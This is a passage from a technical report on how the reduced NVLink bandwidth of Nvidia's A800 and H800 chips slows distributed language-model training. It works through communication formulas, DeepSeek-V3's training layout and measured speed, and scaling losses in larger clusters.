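| Data | Gradients of the weights | 2P(d − 1)/d per step | 6.8 GB | Network |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | 2bsh/t per microbatch | 1.2 GB | Network |
| Tensor | Partial sums of activations and their gradients | 8bsh(t − 1)/t per layer and microbatch | 271 GB | NVLink |
| Expert | Activations and gradients of individual tokens | Up to 4kh per token and layer | Not used | Both |

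About 97% of the bytes in the example are tensor-parallel traffic on NVLink, the one link that Nvidia slowed in the A800 and H800.

### From bytes to time

The time for one step has two parts:

step time = computation time + exposed communication time

Computation time is the number of operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and communication time is the number of bytes sent between chips divided by the bandwidth of the links. Communication lengthens the step only by its exposed part, which is the time when the arithmetic units are idle because they have no other work to do during the transfer.

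*All About Rooflines*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives upper and lower bounds on the time a step takes. The upper bound is the sum of the computation and communication times, which applies when the two don't overlap, and the lower bound is the longer of the two times, which applies when they overlap perfectly. The upper bound is at most twice the lower bound.

For tensor parallelism in a dense transformer, both times follow from the dimensions of the model. Narayanan and colleagues count 24h² operations per token and layer in the forward pass, of which 8h² are in the attention part's weight matrices and 16h² in the feed-forward part. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 72h². Each of the t chips does an equal share:

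operations per chip, per token and layer = 72h²/t

The traffic formula gives 8h(t − 1)/t numbers per token and layer, and each 16-bit number is two bytes:

bytes sent per chip, per token and layer = 16h(t − 1)/t

Dividing the operations by the chip's arithmetic rate F and the bytes by its one-way NVLink bandwidth B gives the two times. Their ratio is:

communication time ÷ computation time = 2(t − 1)F/(9hB)

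The ratio of communication time to arithmetic time does not depend on the number of layers or the batch size, because both times grow in proportion to each. Wider models have a lower ratio because arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only in proportion to it. Faster arithmetic raises the ratio unless the links speed up by the same factor.

B must be the one-way figure because the formula counts only the bytes a chip sends.

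### The A800 and H800 compared with the originals

The table applies the formula to eight chips (t = 8) and GPT-3's width (h = 12,288). The last column shows the highest utilization possible with no overlap, if tensor-parallel traffic is the only source of delay.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | NVLink, one way (GB/s) | Communication ÷ computation | Same, at 70% of peak arithmetic | Highest utilization without overlap |
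|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 300 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 88% |
| A800 | 312 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 84% |
| H100 | 989 | 450 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 78% |
| H800 | 989 | 200 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 62% |

If communication and computation don't overlap, a step takes about 6% longer on the A800 than on the A100 (1.20 ÷ 1.13) and about 27% longer on the H800 than on the H100 (1.63 ÷ 1.28). The H800 therefore completes about 21% fewer steps per day than the H100.

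In the worked example, an H100 at its peak rate would spend 2.16 seconds per step on arithmetic and 0.60 seconds on tensor-parallel traffic. An H800 would spend the same time on arithmetic but 1.35 seconds on the traffic.

Chips don't reach their peak rate even in large matrix multiplications. How To Scale Your Model reports that the H100 usually reaches 80–85% of it. If chips reach only 70%, a more pessimistic assumption, computation takes longer while communication time stays the same, so slower links lengthen the step by less. The H800's step is then 20% longer than the H100's, and the A800's is 4% longer than the A100's.

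Links also fall short of their ratings. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB/s of the H800's rated 200 GB/s. If all four chips reached 80% of their rated bandwidth and 70% of their peak arithmetic, the H800's step would be 24% longer and the A800's 5% longer. The slowdown therefore depends little on how far the chips fall below their ratings, as long as arithmetic and links fall short by similar amounts.

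Measurements on unrestricted chips agree fairly well with the formula. In *FLUX*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3 and the smaller Llama 2 70B on clusters of 128 chips with eight-way tensor parallelism. On A100s with NVLink, tensor-parallel communication took about 8–11% of the time. The formula gives 8% for GPT-3 at 70% of peak arithmetic and 12% at full peak. On A100s connected only by PCI Express, which had about a tenth of the bandwidth, communication took 40–75% of the time in training and in reading prompts. The formula gives 47–56%.

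### Why the same cap cost the H100 more

Under the 2022 limit, Nvidia gave the A800 and H800, its reduced-bandwidth versions of the A100 and H100, the same NVLink bandwidth. Relative to computation time, the cut added about five times as much communication time for the H100 as for the A100. The H100 lost 56% of its bandwidth and the A100 lost a third, so the added delay per byte was 1.7 times as large for the H100. The H100 also does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, so the same delay wastes 3.2 times as many operations. Even if Nvidia had cut the H100's bandwidth by only a third, its training step would have grown by 11%, compared with 6% for the A100.

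Faster arithmetic makes communication more important even without export controls. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that utilization under the best layouts fell from 59.67% on A100 clusters to 40.77% on H100 clusters. The paper attributes the decline to more exposed communication, because arithmetic speed more than tripled between the two chips while NVLink bandwidth rose only 50%. The trend continued with the B200, which, according to Hazy Research, has 7.2 times the A100's arithmetic rate but only 3 times its NVLink bandwidth.

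A fixed bandwidth cap therefore becomes more restrictive with each generation of chips. If Nvidia sold a B200 with the H800's 400 GB/s of NVLink, the ratio of communication time to computation time would rise from 0.32 to 1.42. Communication would then lengthen the training step even if it overlapped perfectly with computation.

The H20 is at the other extreme, with full-speed NVLink and slow arithmetic. Its ratio is only 0.04, so tensor-parallel traffic barely delays it.

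### How much of the loss overlap can hide

All four ratios in the table are below 1, so with perfect overlap every chip would finish its communication before its computation, and the H800 would train this model as fast as the H100. The H800's step is between 0% and 27% longer than the H100's, depending on how well the software overlaps communication with computation.

Tensor-parallel traffic is the hardest of the four kinds to hide, because the next operation usually needs the result of the all-reduce before it can start. In the backward pass, a chip can compute the gradients of its weights during the all-reduce for the activation gradients, as Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism*. The forward pass has no comparable work to overlap with its traffic. If only the backward half of the traffic is hidden, the H800's step is 15% longer than the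 H100's and the A800's is 3% longer than the A100's. The H800 can only just hide the backward half, which takes 0.31 times as long as all its computation, because the weight gradients that must cover it are a third of the computation.

Some pipeline schedules, known as zero-bubble schedules, postpone the weight-gradient calculations to fill idle time, so those calculations can no longer overlap with the all-reduces. Qi and colleagues calculate that one such schedule doubles the exposed tensor-parallel communication. Their own schedule pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that each can compute while the other communicates. On up to 32 A800s, it raised throughput by up to 12% for language models.

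Chang and colleagues split each matrix multiplication into small tiles within a single program, which sends each tile as soon as it is finished. At GPT-3's width, this hid an average of 72% of the communication on H800s and 63% on A100s with NVLink. If an H100 hid the same 72%, the H800's step would be only 9% longer than the H100's. The share hidden on the H800 ranged from 37% to 93%, depending on the operation and the number of tokens, which corresponds to a step between 19% and 2% longer.

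Good overlap takes careful engineering. An earlier method from Nvidia split each multiplication into a few smaller ones, which use the chip less efficiently. On average, it hid only 20% of the communication on H800s, and on the A100s with NVLink it was slower than not overlapping.

Overlap can no longer hide all communication once communication takes longer than computation. With eight-way tensor parallelism and chips running at peak arithmetic speed, this happens on the H800 when the model's width is below about 7,700, and on the H100 when it is below about 3,400. At a width of 4,096, the H100 could in principle hide all its traffic, but the H800 would take 88% longer even with perfect overlap. Developers would normally divide such a narrow model among fewer chips.

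### Dividing the work differently

A developer can also reduce the traffic itself. If four chips share each layer instead of eight, the ratio falls to three-sevenths of its former value, or 0.27 on the H800 and 0.12 on the H100. But the model still has to fit on 96 chips, so the pipeline grows from 12 stages to 24, and its idle time rises from 11.5% to 24% of working time.

The exchange is worthwhile on the H800. With idle time included and no overlap, it shortens the H800's step by 13% and the H100's by only 3%, so the H800's step goes from 27% longer than the H100's to 13% longer. But each chip must store about twice as many activations, which may not fit in memory.

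Fan and colleagues derive a formula for the number of chips that should share each layer (tensor parallelism) when the weights are also sharded across servers. If overlap is ignored, the best number is proportional to the square root of the ratio of NVLink bandwidth to network bandwidth. This ratio is 9 for an H100 with a 400-gigabit network card and 4 for an H800, so the best number is a third lower for the H800. DeepSeek went further and avoided tensor parallelism when it trained V3 on H800s.

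Such changes are possible because the H800 kept the H100's network between servers. In the example, data-parallel traffic takes 0.14 seconds per step and pipeline traffic takes 0.02 seconds on either chip. Expert-parallel traffic slows only where it uses NVLink within a server. A developer can therefore shift work from the restricted NVLink to the unrestricted network, although network traffic becomes a bigger problem as clusters grow.

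### What the calculation leaves out

The formula describes a plain dense transformer, and common variations move the ratio in both directions.

Many developers also save memory with sequence parallelism, which splits the activations that lie between tensor-parallel regions across chips. Hugging Face treats its traffic as equal to that of plain tensor parallelism, because it replaces each all-reduce with that operation's two phases. Fan and colleagues add an extra gathering step in the backward pass, which raises traffic by 25%. Recomputing all activations also adds traffic, because the chips repeat the forward pass and its all-reduces. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six all-reduces per layer instead of four. Arithmetic rises by only a third, so the ratio of traffic to arithmetic increases by an eighth.

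Low-precision arithmetic has a larger effect. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers at twice the speed but still sends activations as 16-bit numbers, the ratio of communication time to computation time doubles. On the H800 it reaches 1.25, so even perfect overlap can't hide all the communication.

The slower chip also benefits when network switches do the adding in an all-reduce. Nvidia says its SHARP technology halves the data transferred this way, which would roughly halve the ratio if applied to tensor-parallel traffic. Long texts also lower the ratio, because attention between tokens adds arithmetic without adding tensor-parallel traffic. Narayanan and colleagues' count puts the extra arithmetic at about 3% for 2,048 tokens and 44% for 32,768.

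| Assumption changed | Ratio multiplied by | H800 step compared with H100, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27% longer |
| Arithmetic at 70% of peak | 0.7 | 20% longer |
| Sequence parallelism with the extra gathering step | 1.25 | 32% longer |
| All activations recomputed | 1.125 | 30% longer |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit traffic | 2 | 45% longer |
| Switches do the adding | about 0.5 | 15% longer |

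The formula also accounts only for bandwidth and leaves out the fixed delay in communication. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator for running language models, adds a fixed startup time to each all-reduce and closely matches measured times. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that tensor parallelism is sensitive to delay and synchronization because it communicates so often. The delay is minor in the worked example because the messages are large. Each all-reduce takes about 440 microseconds on the H800, and *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (2024) assumes an NVLink delay of 2.5 microseconds, which would add 35 microseconds over the 14 transfers of a ring all-reduce. The fixed delay affects both chips equally and would matter more with smaller microbatches.

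Real runs also lose time to operations limited by memory bandwidth, uneven workloads and hardware failures. Losses that are the same on both chips reduce the H800's percentage disadvantage, so benchmarks of complete training runs are likely to show a smaller gap than the 27% calculated for a step without overlap.

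## How DeepSeek-V3 was designed around the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and published the run's layout and measured speed. In theory, the H800's slower NVLink could lengthen a training step by anywhere from zero to about 25%, depending on what the chips send over it. V3 is a well-documented example of a developer keeping most of the heavy traffic off that link. The two main sources are the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the later hardware paper by Zhao and colleagues.

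### The model and the cluster

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer after the first three contains 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each token passes through the shared expert and eight of the routed ones.

The cluster had 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. Each server also had eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip. Zhao and colleagues say these compensate for the reduced NVLink bandwidth, though H100 servers commonly have the same cards. The network design could support 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the deployment to just over two thousand.

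DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. The 16 stages took up 1,024 chips, so the 2,048-chip cluster ran two such groups in parallel on different data.

### Training without tensor parallelism

DeepSeek did not split individual layers across chips during training. Zhao and colleagues explain that tensor parallelism is inefficient when NVLink bandwidth is limited.

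V3 uses about 0.6 billion weights per token in each layer, close to the number in a dense layer of the same width, so the formula for dense models gives a rough estimate of how much time tensor parallelism would have added. With eight-way tensor parallelism and arithmetic at the 16-bit peak, communication would take 1.07 times as long as computation on the H800 and 0.48 times as long on the H100. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles both ratios, to 2.1 and 0.95. Even perfect overlap could not have hidden that much communication on the H800, and could barely have hidden it on the H100.

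The price of avoiding tensor parallelism is memory, because each chip has to store more weights and activations. DeepSeek made room in several ways:

- The chips discarded the results of normalization and of some attention steps, then recomputed them in the backward pass.
- They stored many activations as 8-bit numbers and the optimizer's running averages as 16-bit numbers.
- A smoothed copy of the weights, used to check progress, stayed in the servers' main memory.

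DeepSeek still uses tensor parallelism when it runs the finished model for users, where splitting a layer shortens the wait for each token.

### Sending tokens to the experts

Expert parallelism produced the heaviest traffic in this layout. DeepSeek calls the outbound transfer "dispatch" and the return transfer "combine". A layer's experts are spread across eight servers, so much of this traffic has to go through the network cards, which run at 50 GB/s each.

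Zhao and colleagues calculate the saving in units of t, the time to send one token through a network card. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, dispatch takes 8t. When several of the experts are in the same server, the sending chip can send one copy there, and the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the other chips that need it. Dispatch to M servers then takes Mt, however many experts the token uses in each.

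DeepSeek also limited M to four. The model's router scores every expert for each token. It adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the eight experts from those servers. Dispatch therefore never takes more than 4t, half the worst case.

The average saving from the limit is smaller. If the router chose eight of the 256 experts at random, they would sit on 5.3 servers on average. Sending one copy per server would cut the time from 8t to 5.3t, and the four-server limit would cut it by another quarter, to 4t. But the limit sometimes keeps a token from reaching one of its eight best-scoring experts. DeepSeek tested the routing on smaller models first, but Zhao and colleagues give no figure for its effect on accuracy.

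Dispatch also used 8-bit numbers, which halved its volume compared with 16-bit ones. The results came back in 16 bits because they need more precision. The round trip therefore took three bytes per number instead of four, or 25% less. DeepSeek tested a logarithmic 8-bit format for the return trip and found it more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats. But encoding and decoding could have added 50–100% overhead to the transfer, so the final run did not use the format.

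The training run processed about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, with 16-bit numbers and a separate copy for each of eight servers, the forward and backward passes would have needed about 41 GB/s of network traffic per chip. Zhao and colleagues treat 40 GB/s as a realistic rate for a 50 GB/s card, so this traffic would have filled the network. Using 8-bit dispatch and at most four servers reduced the traffic to at most about 15 GB/s.

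NVLink had spare capacity. The same calculation gives at most 31 GB/s of expert traffic on it, compared with the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek measured as achievable. The technical report similarly notes that NVLink was about 3.2 times as fast as a network card, so a token could use 3.2 experts per server before forwarding over NVLink became the slower step. V3 needs only two per server when a token goes to four servers. At 3.2 per server, the model could have used 13 experts per token instead of eight at the same communication cost.

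### Chip time spent on communication

Forwarding tokens between the network and NVLink takes up part of the chip. The H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them, about 15%, to communication during training. These units forwarded data, copied it between buffers, converted number formats and added up the experts' results, while their matrix-multiplication hardware was almost unused.

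The remaining 112 units have a combined 16-bit peak of about 839 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 989 trillion for the whole chip. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for these communication tasks.

### Hiding the rest with DualPipe

Even with less traffic, communication took about as long as computation before the two were overlapped, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The byte counts are consistent with this. At 50 GB/s, expert traffic would take 0.8 times as long as the arithmetic at the chip's 16-bit peak and 1.6 times at its 8-bit peak.

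DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to run computation and communication at the same time. It pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another and splits each into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. While one microbatch's tokens are in transit, the chip does arithmetic for the other. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, which also reduces the time stages spend waiting for work.

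The table applies the technical report's formulas to 16 stages. F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for a full backward pass, and W is the part of B spent on weight gradients. FB is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pass. For illustration, arithmetic takes one unit of time in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, including one for weight gradients. The communication column adds one unit of transfer time to each pass, but DualPipe hides this time in overlapped pairs.

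| Schedule | Idle time per step | Without communication | With communication | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1F1B) | (p − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 75 | 1 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB1P) | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W) | 14 | 21 | 2 |

DualPipe is hardly better than the zero-bubble schedule when there is no communication to hide, but cuts idle time by more than half when there is a lot of communication. It also shortens working time, because transfers no longer add to it.

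The second copy of the weights takes up little memory in V3 because the experts are spread over so many chips. The copy may not have been necessary. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes later work that removes the two-way feeding with a "cut-in-half" procedure.

### The measured speed

The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. Each step took 19.93 seconds and covered 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues break the step down by phase:

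| Phase | Seconds | Share of step |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped forward and backward passes | 13.95 | 70% |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 2.06 | 10% |
| Other backward passes, for inputs | 1.99 | 10% |
| Other forward passes | 1.13 | 6% |
| Other weight-gradient calculations | 0.48 | 2% |
| Optimizer | 0.29 | 1% |

DualPipe's overlap therefore covered about 70% of the step. Most of the rest was the filling and emptying of the pipeline.

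DeepSeek measured 432 trillion FLOP/s per chip when counting the operations for full attention, and 385 trillion when counting only those for causal attention. These speeds give MFUs of 43.73% and 38.94% relative to the chip's 16-bit peak.

### Reconstructing the run's compute

The published figures are enough for both a model count and a hardware count of V3's pretraining compute. For the model count, Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion operations per token, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

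250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.70 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware count starts from the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining, which is 9.59 billion chip-seconds. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, nominal compute is 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying by the causal MFU gives achieved compute:

9.48 × 10^24 × 38.94% = 3.69 × 10^24 FLOP

The two answers differ by less than 1% if both count attention operations the same way. The published figure of 250 billion operations per token uses the causal count, since the daily token count and the causal speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s imply the same number. The full count implies about 280 billion. Multiplying nominal compute by 43.73%, the full-count utilization, and comparing the result with the 250-billion figure would therefore create a false discrepancy of 12%.

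| | Causal attention count | Full attention count |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 280 billion |
| Model count (FLOP) | 3.70 × 10^24 | 4.15 × 10^24 |
| Hardware count (FLOP) | 3.69 × 10^24 | 4.15 × 10^24 |
| Utilization of the 16-bit peak | 38.9% | 43.7% |
| Utilization of the 8-bit peak | 19.5% | 21.9% |

The agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but it doesn't independently confirm them. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which matches the steady daily rate and gives exactly 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek may have calculated the total from that rate instead of adding up the cluster's logs, in which case the total would leave out any slow periods. The technical report does state that the run had no rollbacks.

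Utilization halves when measured against the H800's 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion operations per second, because nominal compute doubles to 1.90 × 10^25 FLOP while achieved compute stays the same. Neither peak fits V3 perfectly, because its large matrix multiplications use 8-bit numbers but attention, normalization, the router and the output layer keep a higher precision.

The 8-bit calculations also required extra work to limit errors. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek therefore moved partial sums to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 products and finished the addition there in 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

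### How much of the design was due to the cap

There is no controlled comparison of this run with one on H100s, so the effect of the NVLink cap can only be inferred. Zhao and colleagues compared two network layouts and got nearly identical speeds (272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day), but both used H800s.

The decision not to use tensor parallelism is the one most clearly connected to the cap, since DeepSeek's engineers give limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason. But a lab with H100s might well have made the same choice for this model. Even at full NVLink speed, tensor-parallel traffic would have taken almost as long as the 8-bit arithmetic, and the technical report calls the method "costly" without mentioning the cap.

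The four-server limit has a different purpose, which is to reduce traffic on the network cards, and these are the same for the H800 and H100. NVLink's speed advantage over the network card is larger on the H100, so sending one copy to a server and forwarding it inside is even more attractive there. DeepSeek-V2 already had a similar limit on the number of chips per token.

Developers also commonly use mixture-of-experts models and overlap communication with computation on unrestricted chips. Google published GShard, an earlier mixture-of-experts system, before the United States restricted any AI chips. The H100 has the same 8-bit arithmetic as the H800, and halving the time spent on multiplication appeals to any developer. The cap may have made DeepSeek work harder on these methods, but it was not the only reason to use them.

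If DeepSeek had run the same program on 2,048 H100s, the gain would probably have been small. The network cards would still have carried the same traffic, and NVLink already had spare capacity. Freeing all 20 communication units would have added at most 18% to the arithmetic capacity (132 ÷ 112), but most of those units would still have been needed to handle the network traffic. A program redesigned for the H100 might have gained more, perhaps by combining some tensor parallelism with a shorter pipeline.

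The cap therefore accounts for at most part of the gap between an MFU of 39% or 44% and full utilization. Pipeline idle time, 8-bit conversions and network traffic would have lowered utilization on an H100 as well. The cap probably also added engineering work, which no compute figure includes. DeepSeek wrote its own communication programs, down to custom low-level instructions, and tuned them by hand.

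### DeepSeek's later designs

DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

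V4 keeps the mixture-of-experts design and an adapted DualPipe, but it drops the limit on how many servers a token may reach. This suggests that the limit had been a concession to the hardware rather than a way to improve the model. DeepSeek redesigned the division of work to keep training efficient without it. A new feature also widens the connections between layers, which adds traffic between pipeline stages, and DeepSeek accepted a 6.7% increase in the time for the overlapped part of the pipeline.

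The new software also overlaps communication with computation more finely by processing the experts in small groups. A chip can compute one group while it receives tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made general inference 1.50–1.73 times as fast as it was with separate communication and computation steps.

DeepSeek derived a rule for how much bandwidth such a design needs. For each token and expert, the chip does 6hd operations, where h is the width of the model and d the inner width of the expert. It exchanges 3h bytes, one byte per number for dispatch and two for the return. Communication can be fully hidden if

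peak FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. The table applies the rule to several links, counting bandwidth in one direction.

| Link | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Arithmetic it can support (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip's 8-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
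| H800 NVLink | 200 | 1,229 | 1,980 |
| H100 NVLink | 450 | 2,765 | 1,980 |
| B200 NVLink | 900 | 5,530 | 4,500 |
| 400-gigabit network card, H800 or H100 | 50 | 307 | 1,980 |

By this rule, if all of a layer's experts were on chips connected by NVLink, an H100 could hide the traffic behind computation at its 8-bit peak, but an H800, with its capped bandwidth, could not. Bandwidth above the threshold brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of raising bandwidth "unconditionally". In practice, chips run below their peak, which lowers the bandwidth they need. V3's experts were spread across several eight-chip servers, so they depended on the much slower network cards.

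### DeepSeek's later hardware

DeepSeek appears to have moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips for V4. In November 2026, Will DePue analyzed the published weights of Chinese models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random weights, and traces of those starting values survive in the finished model. DePue searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. V3's weights matched the generation of the H100 and H800, V4-Flash's matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro's matched the GB200 or GB300.

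The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It detects which chips created the starting weights, which is evidence, but not proof, that the same chips did the training. It also cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Exporting these chips to China requires a US license.

If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on GB200s, fast links may have connected up to 72 chips instead of eight, which could explain why the limit on servers was no longer needed. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro's training took 2,000–2,500 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The estimate assumes 35% utilization and a run of two to three months. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips for V3, which used 2,048.

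DeepSeek is also preparing its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication and expert communication in September 2026. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

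Running a model is easier than training one, and Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. The most relevant result so far is from a Huawei-led team, not DeepSeek. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all the parameters of DeepSeek's finished model. Such post-training can take far less compute than pretraining, and for V3 it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used in training.

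A larger test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the claim to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper that cited several industry sources.

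## Larger clusters and training methods that communicate less

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but the largest projects use tens or hundreds of thousands. As a run spreads over more servers, its speed depends more on the network between them and the fixed delay of each message, and less on NVLink. The A800 and H800 kept the full speed of their network cards, so most of the losses from spreading a run over more servers are the same on restricted and unrestricted chips.

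### Why utilization falls at a fixed batch size

If a developer doubles the number of data-parallel copies of a model without enlarging the batch, each copy has half as many tokens to process. Each copy must still exchange one gradient for every weight, so computation time halves while communication time stays the same.

In a dense model, a chip that holds P weights does 6Pn operations per step, where n is the number of tokens its copy processes. It also sends about 2P numbers, or 4P bytes at 16 bits. With an arithmetic rate F and a one-way network bandwidth B, the ratio of the two times is:

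communication time ÷ computation time = (4P ÷ B) ÷ (6Pn ÷ F) = (2/3) × F ÷ (B × n)

For a chip with 989 trillion FLOP/s and a 50 GB/s network card, communication takes as long as computation when each copy of the model processes about 13,200 tokens per step, regardless of the model's size. A batch of 16 million tokens can therefore be split across about 1,200 copies before reaching that point. This limit is the same for the H100 and the H800.

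The H100 and H800 perform differently only if the chips in a server hold the same weights, as they can with a small model. In that case, the chips add up their gradients over NVLink before sending the sum through the server's eight network cards, which together carry 400 GB/s. The H100's NVLink is fast enough to use all of that bandwidth, but the H800's is not.

Faster chips need more tokens per copy. A B200 with the same 50 GB/s network card would need about 30,000, and its NVLink would be 18 times as fast as that card, compared with 9 times on the H100. The GB300 systems that Fan and colleagues used have 100 GB/s of network bandwidth per chip, which lowers the ratio to 9 and the requirement to about 15,000 tokens.

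Mixture-of-experts models also need more tokens per copy, because the chips must synchronize the gradients of all the weights even though each token uses only some of them. V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses per token, which raises the requirement to about 240,000 tokens per copy. Its two copies processed 31 million tokens each, so gradient traffic added little to training time.

As a training run grows, it often reaches a different limit first. The table extends the earlier example of a GPT-3-sized model, with 96 chips per copy and a batch of 1,536 sequences. It assumes H100s or H800s running at peak speed and a simple pipeline schedule.

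| Copies | Chips | Computation per step (seconds) | Gradient traffic per step (seconds) | Pipeline idle time ÷ working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 2.16 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 64 | 6,144 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 46% |
| 128 | 12,288 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 256 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 183% |

With 128 copies, gradient traffic still takes only about half as long as computation, but the pipeline is idle for almost as long as it works because each copy has just 12 sequences to feed through its 12 stages. Better schedules reduce the idle time, but the zero-bubble schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe would need at least 23 microbatches to keep 12 stages busy.

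### The cost of a larger batch

Developers can give each chip more work by enlarging the batch, but beyond a certain size this wastes computation. A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and once the estimate is accurate, averaging over more text barely improves it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for how much one step reduces the model's prediction error:

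improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement, and each token contributes half as much as it would in a very small batch. At twice the critical size, each token contributes a third as much as in a very small batch. A larger batch can therefore raise utilization while reducing how much the model learns per operation, and achieved compute reflects only the higher utilization.

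The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so larger runs can use larger batches. How quickly it rises is one of the main uncertainties about how far training can scale.

### Measured losses

The steepest measured decline in MFU comes from training with a very small batch. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on batches of 32 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens. Going from 2 servers of eight H100s to 32 servers cut MFU from 40% to below 15%, leaving only 512 tokens per chip. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that MFU fell only from 53% on 4 A100 servers to 46% on 64 for a model of the same size with a batch of about 4 million tokens.

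Utilization can fall even if each chip keeps the same amount of work. In another test in the H100 study, every chip processed two sequences per step, and speed per chip fell by 37% as the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 chips. Power use per chip fell by only 6%, so the same work used more electricity. Communication should have taken only about a fifth as long as computation if bandwidth were the only limit. The study attributes the loss to fully sharded data parallelism, which collects the weights by passing pieces around a ring of chips. With more chips, the pieces are smaller and each must pass through more chips, so fixed delays take up most of the time.

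Splitting the model over a few chips, called tensor parallelism, shortened those rings. Adding it on 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53%, which brought the speed per chip almost back to the level measured on 128 chips. The choice of layout therefore caused most of the 37% loss.

The best recent results show much smaller losses. Fan and colleagues ran a 2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on up to 12,288 GB300 chips. They kept the most frequent weight transfers for the dense layers inside racks of 72 chips connected by NVLink.

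| Model and chips | Batch | Increase in cluster size | Change in speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, H100 | 131,000 tokens, fixed | 16 to 256 chips | More than 60% lower |
| 7 billion parameters, H100 | 8,192 tokens per chip | 128 to 2,048 chips | 37% lower |
| 7 billion parameters, A100 | About 4 million tokens, fixed | 4 to 64 servers | 13% lower |
| 2 trillion parameters, GB300 | 101 million tokens, fixed | 6,144 to 12,288 chips | 8% lower |
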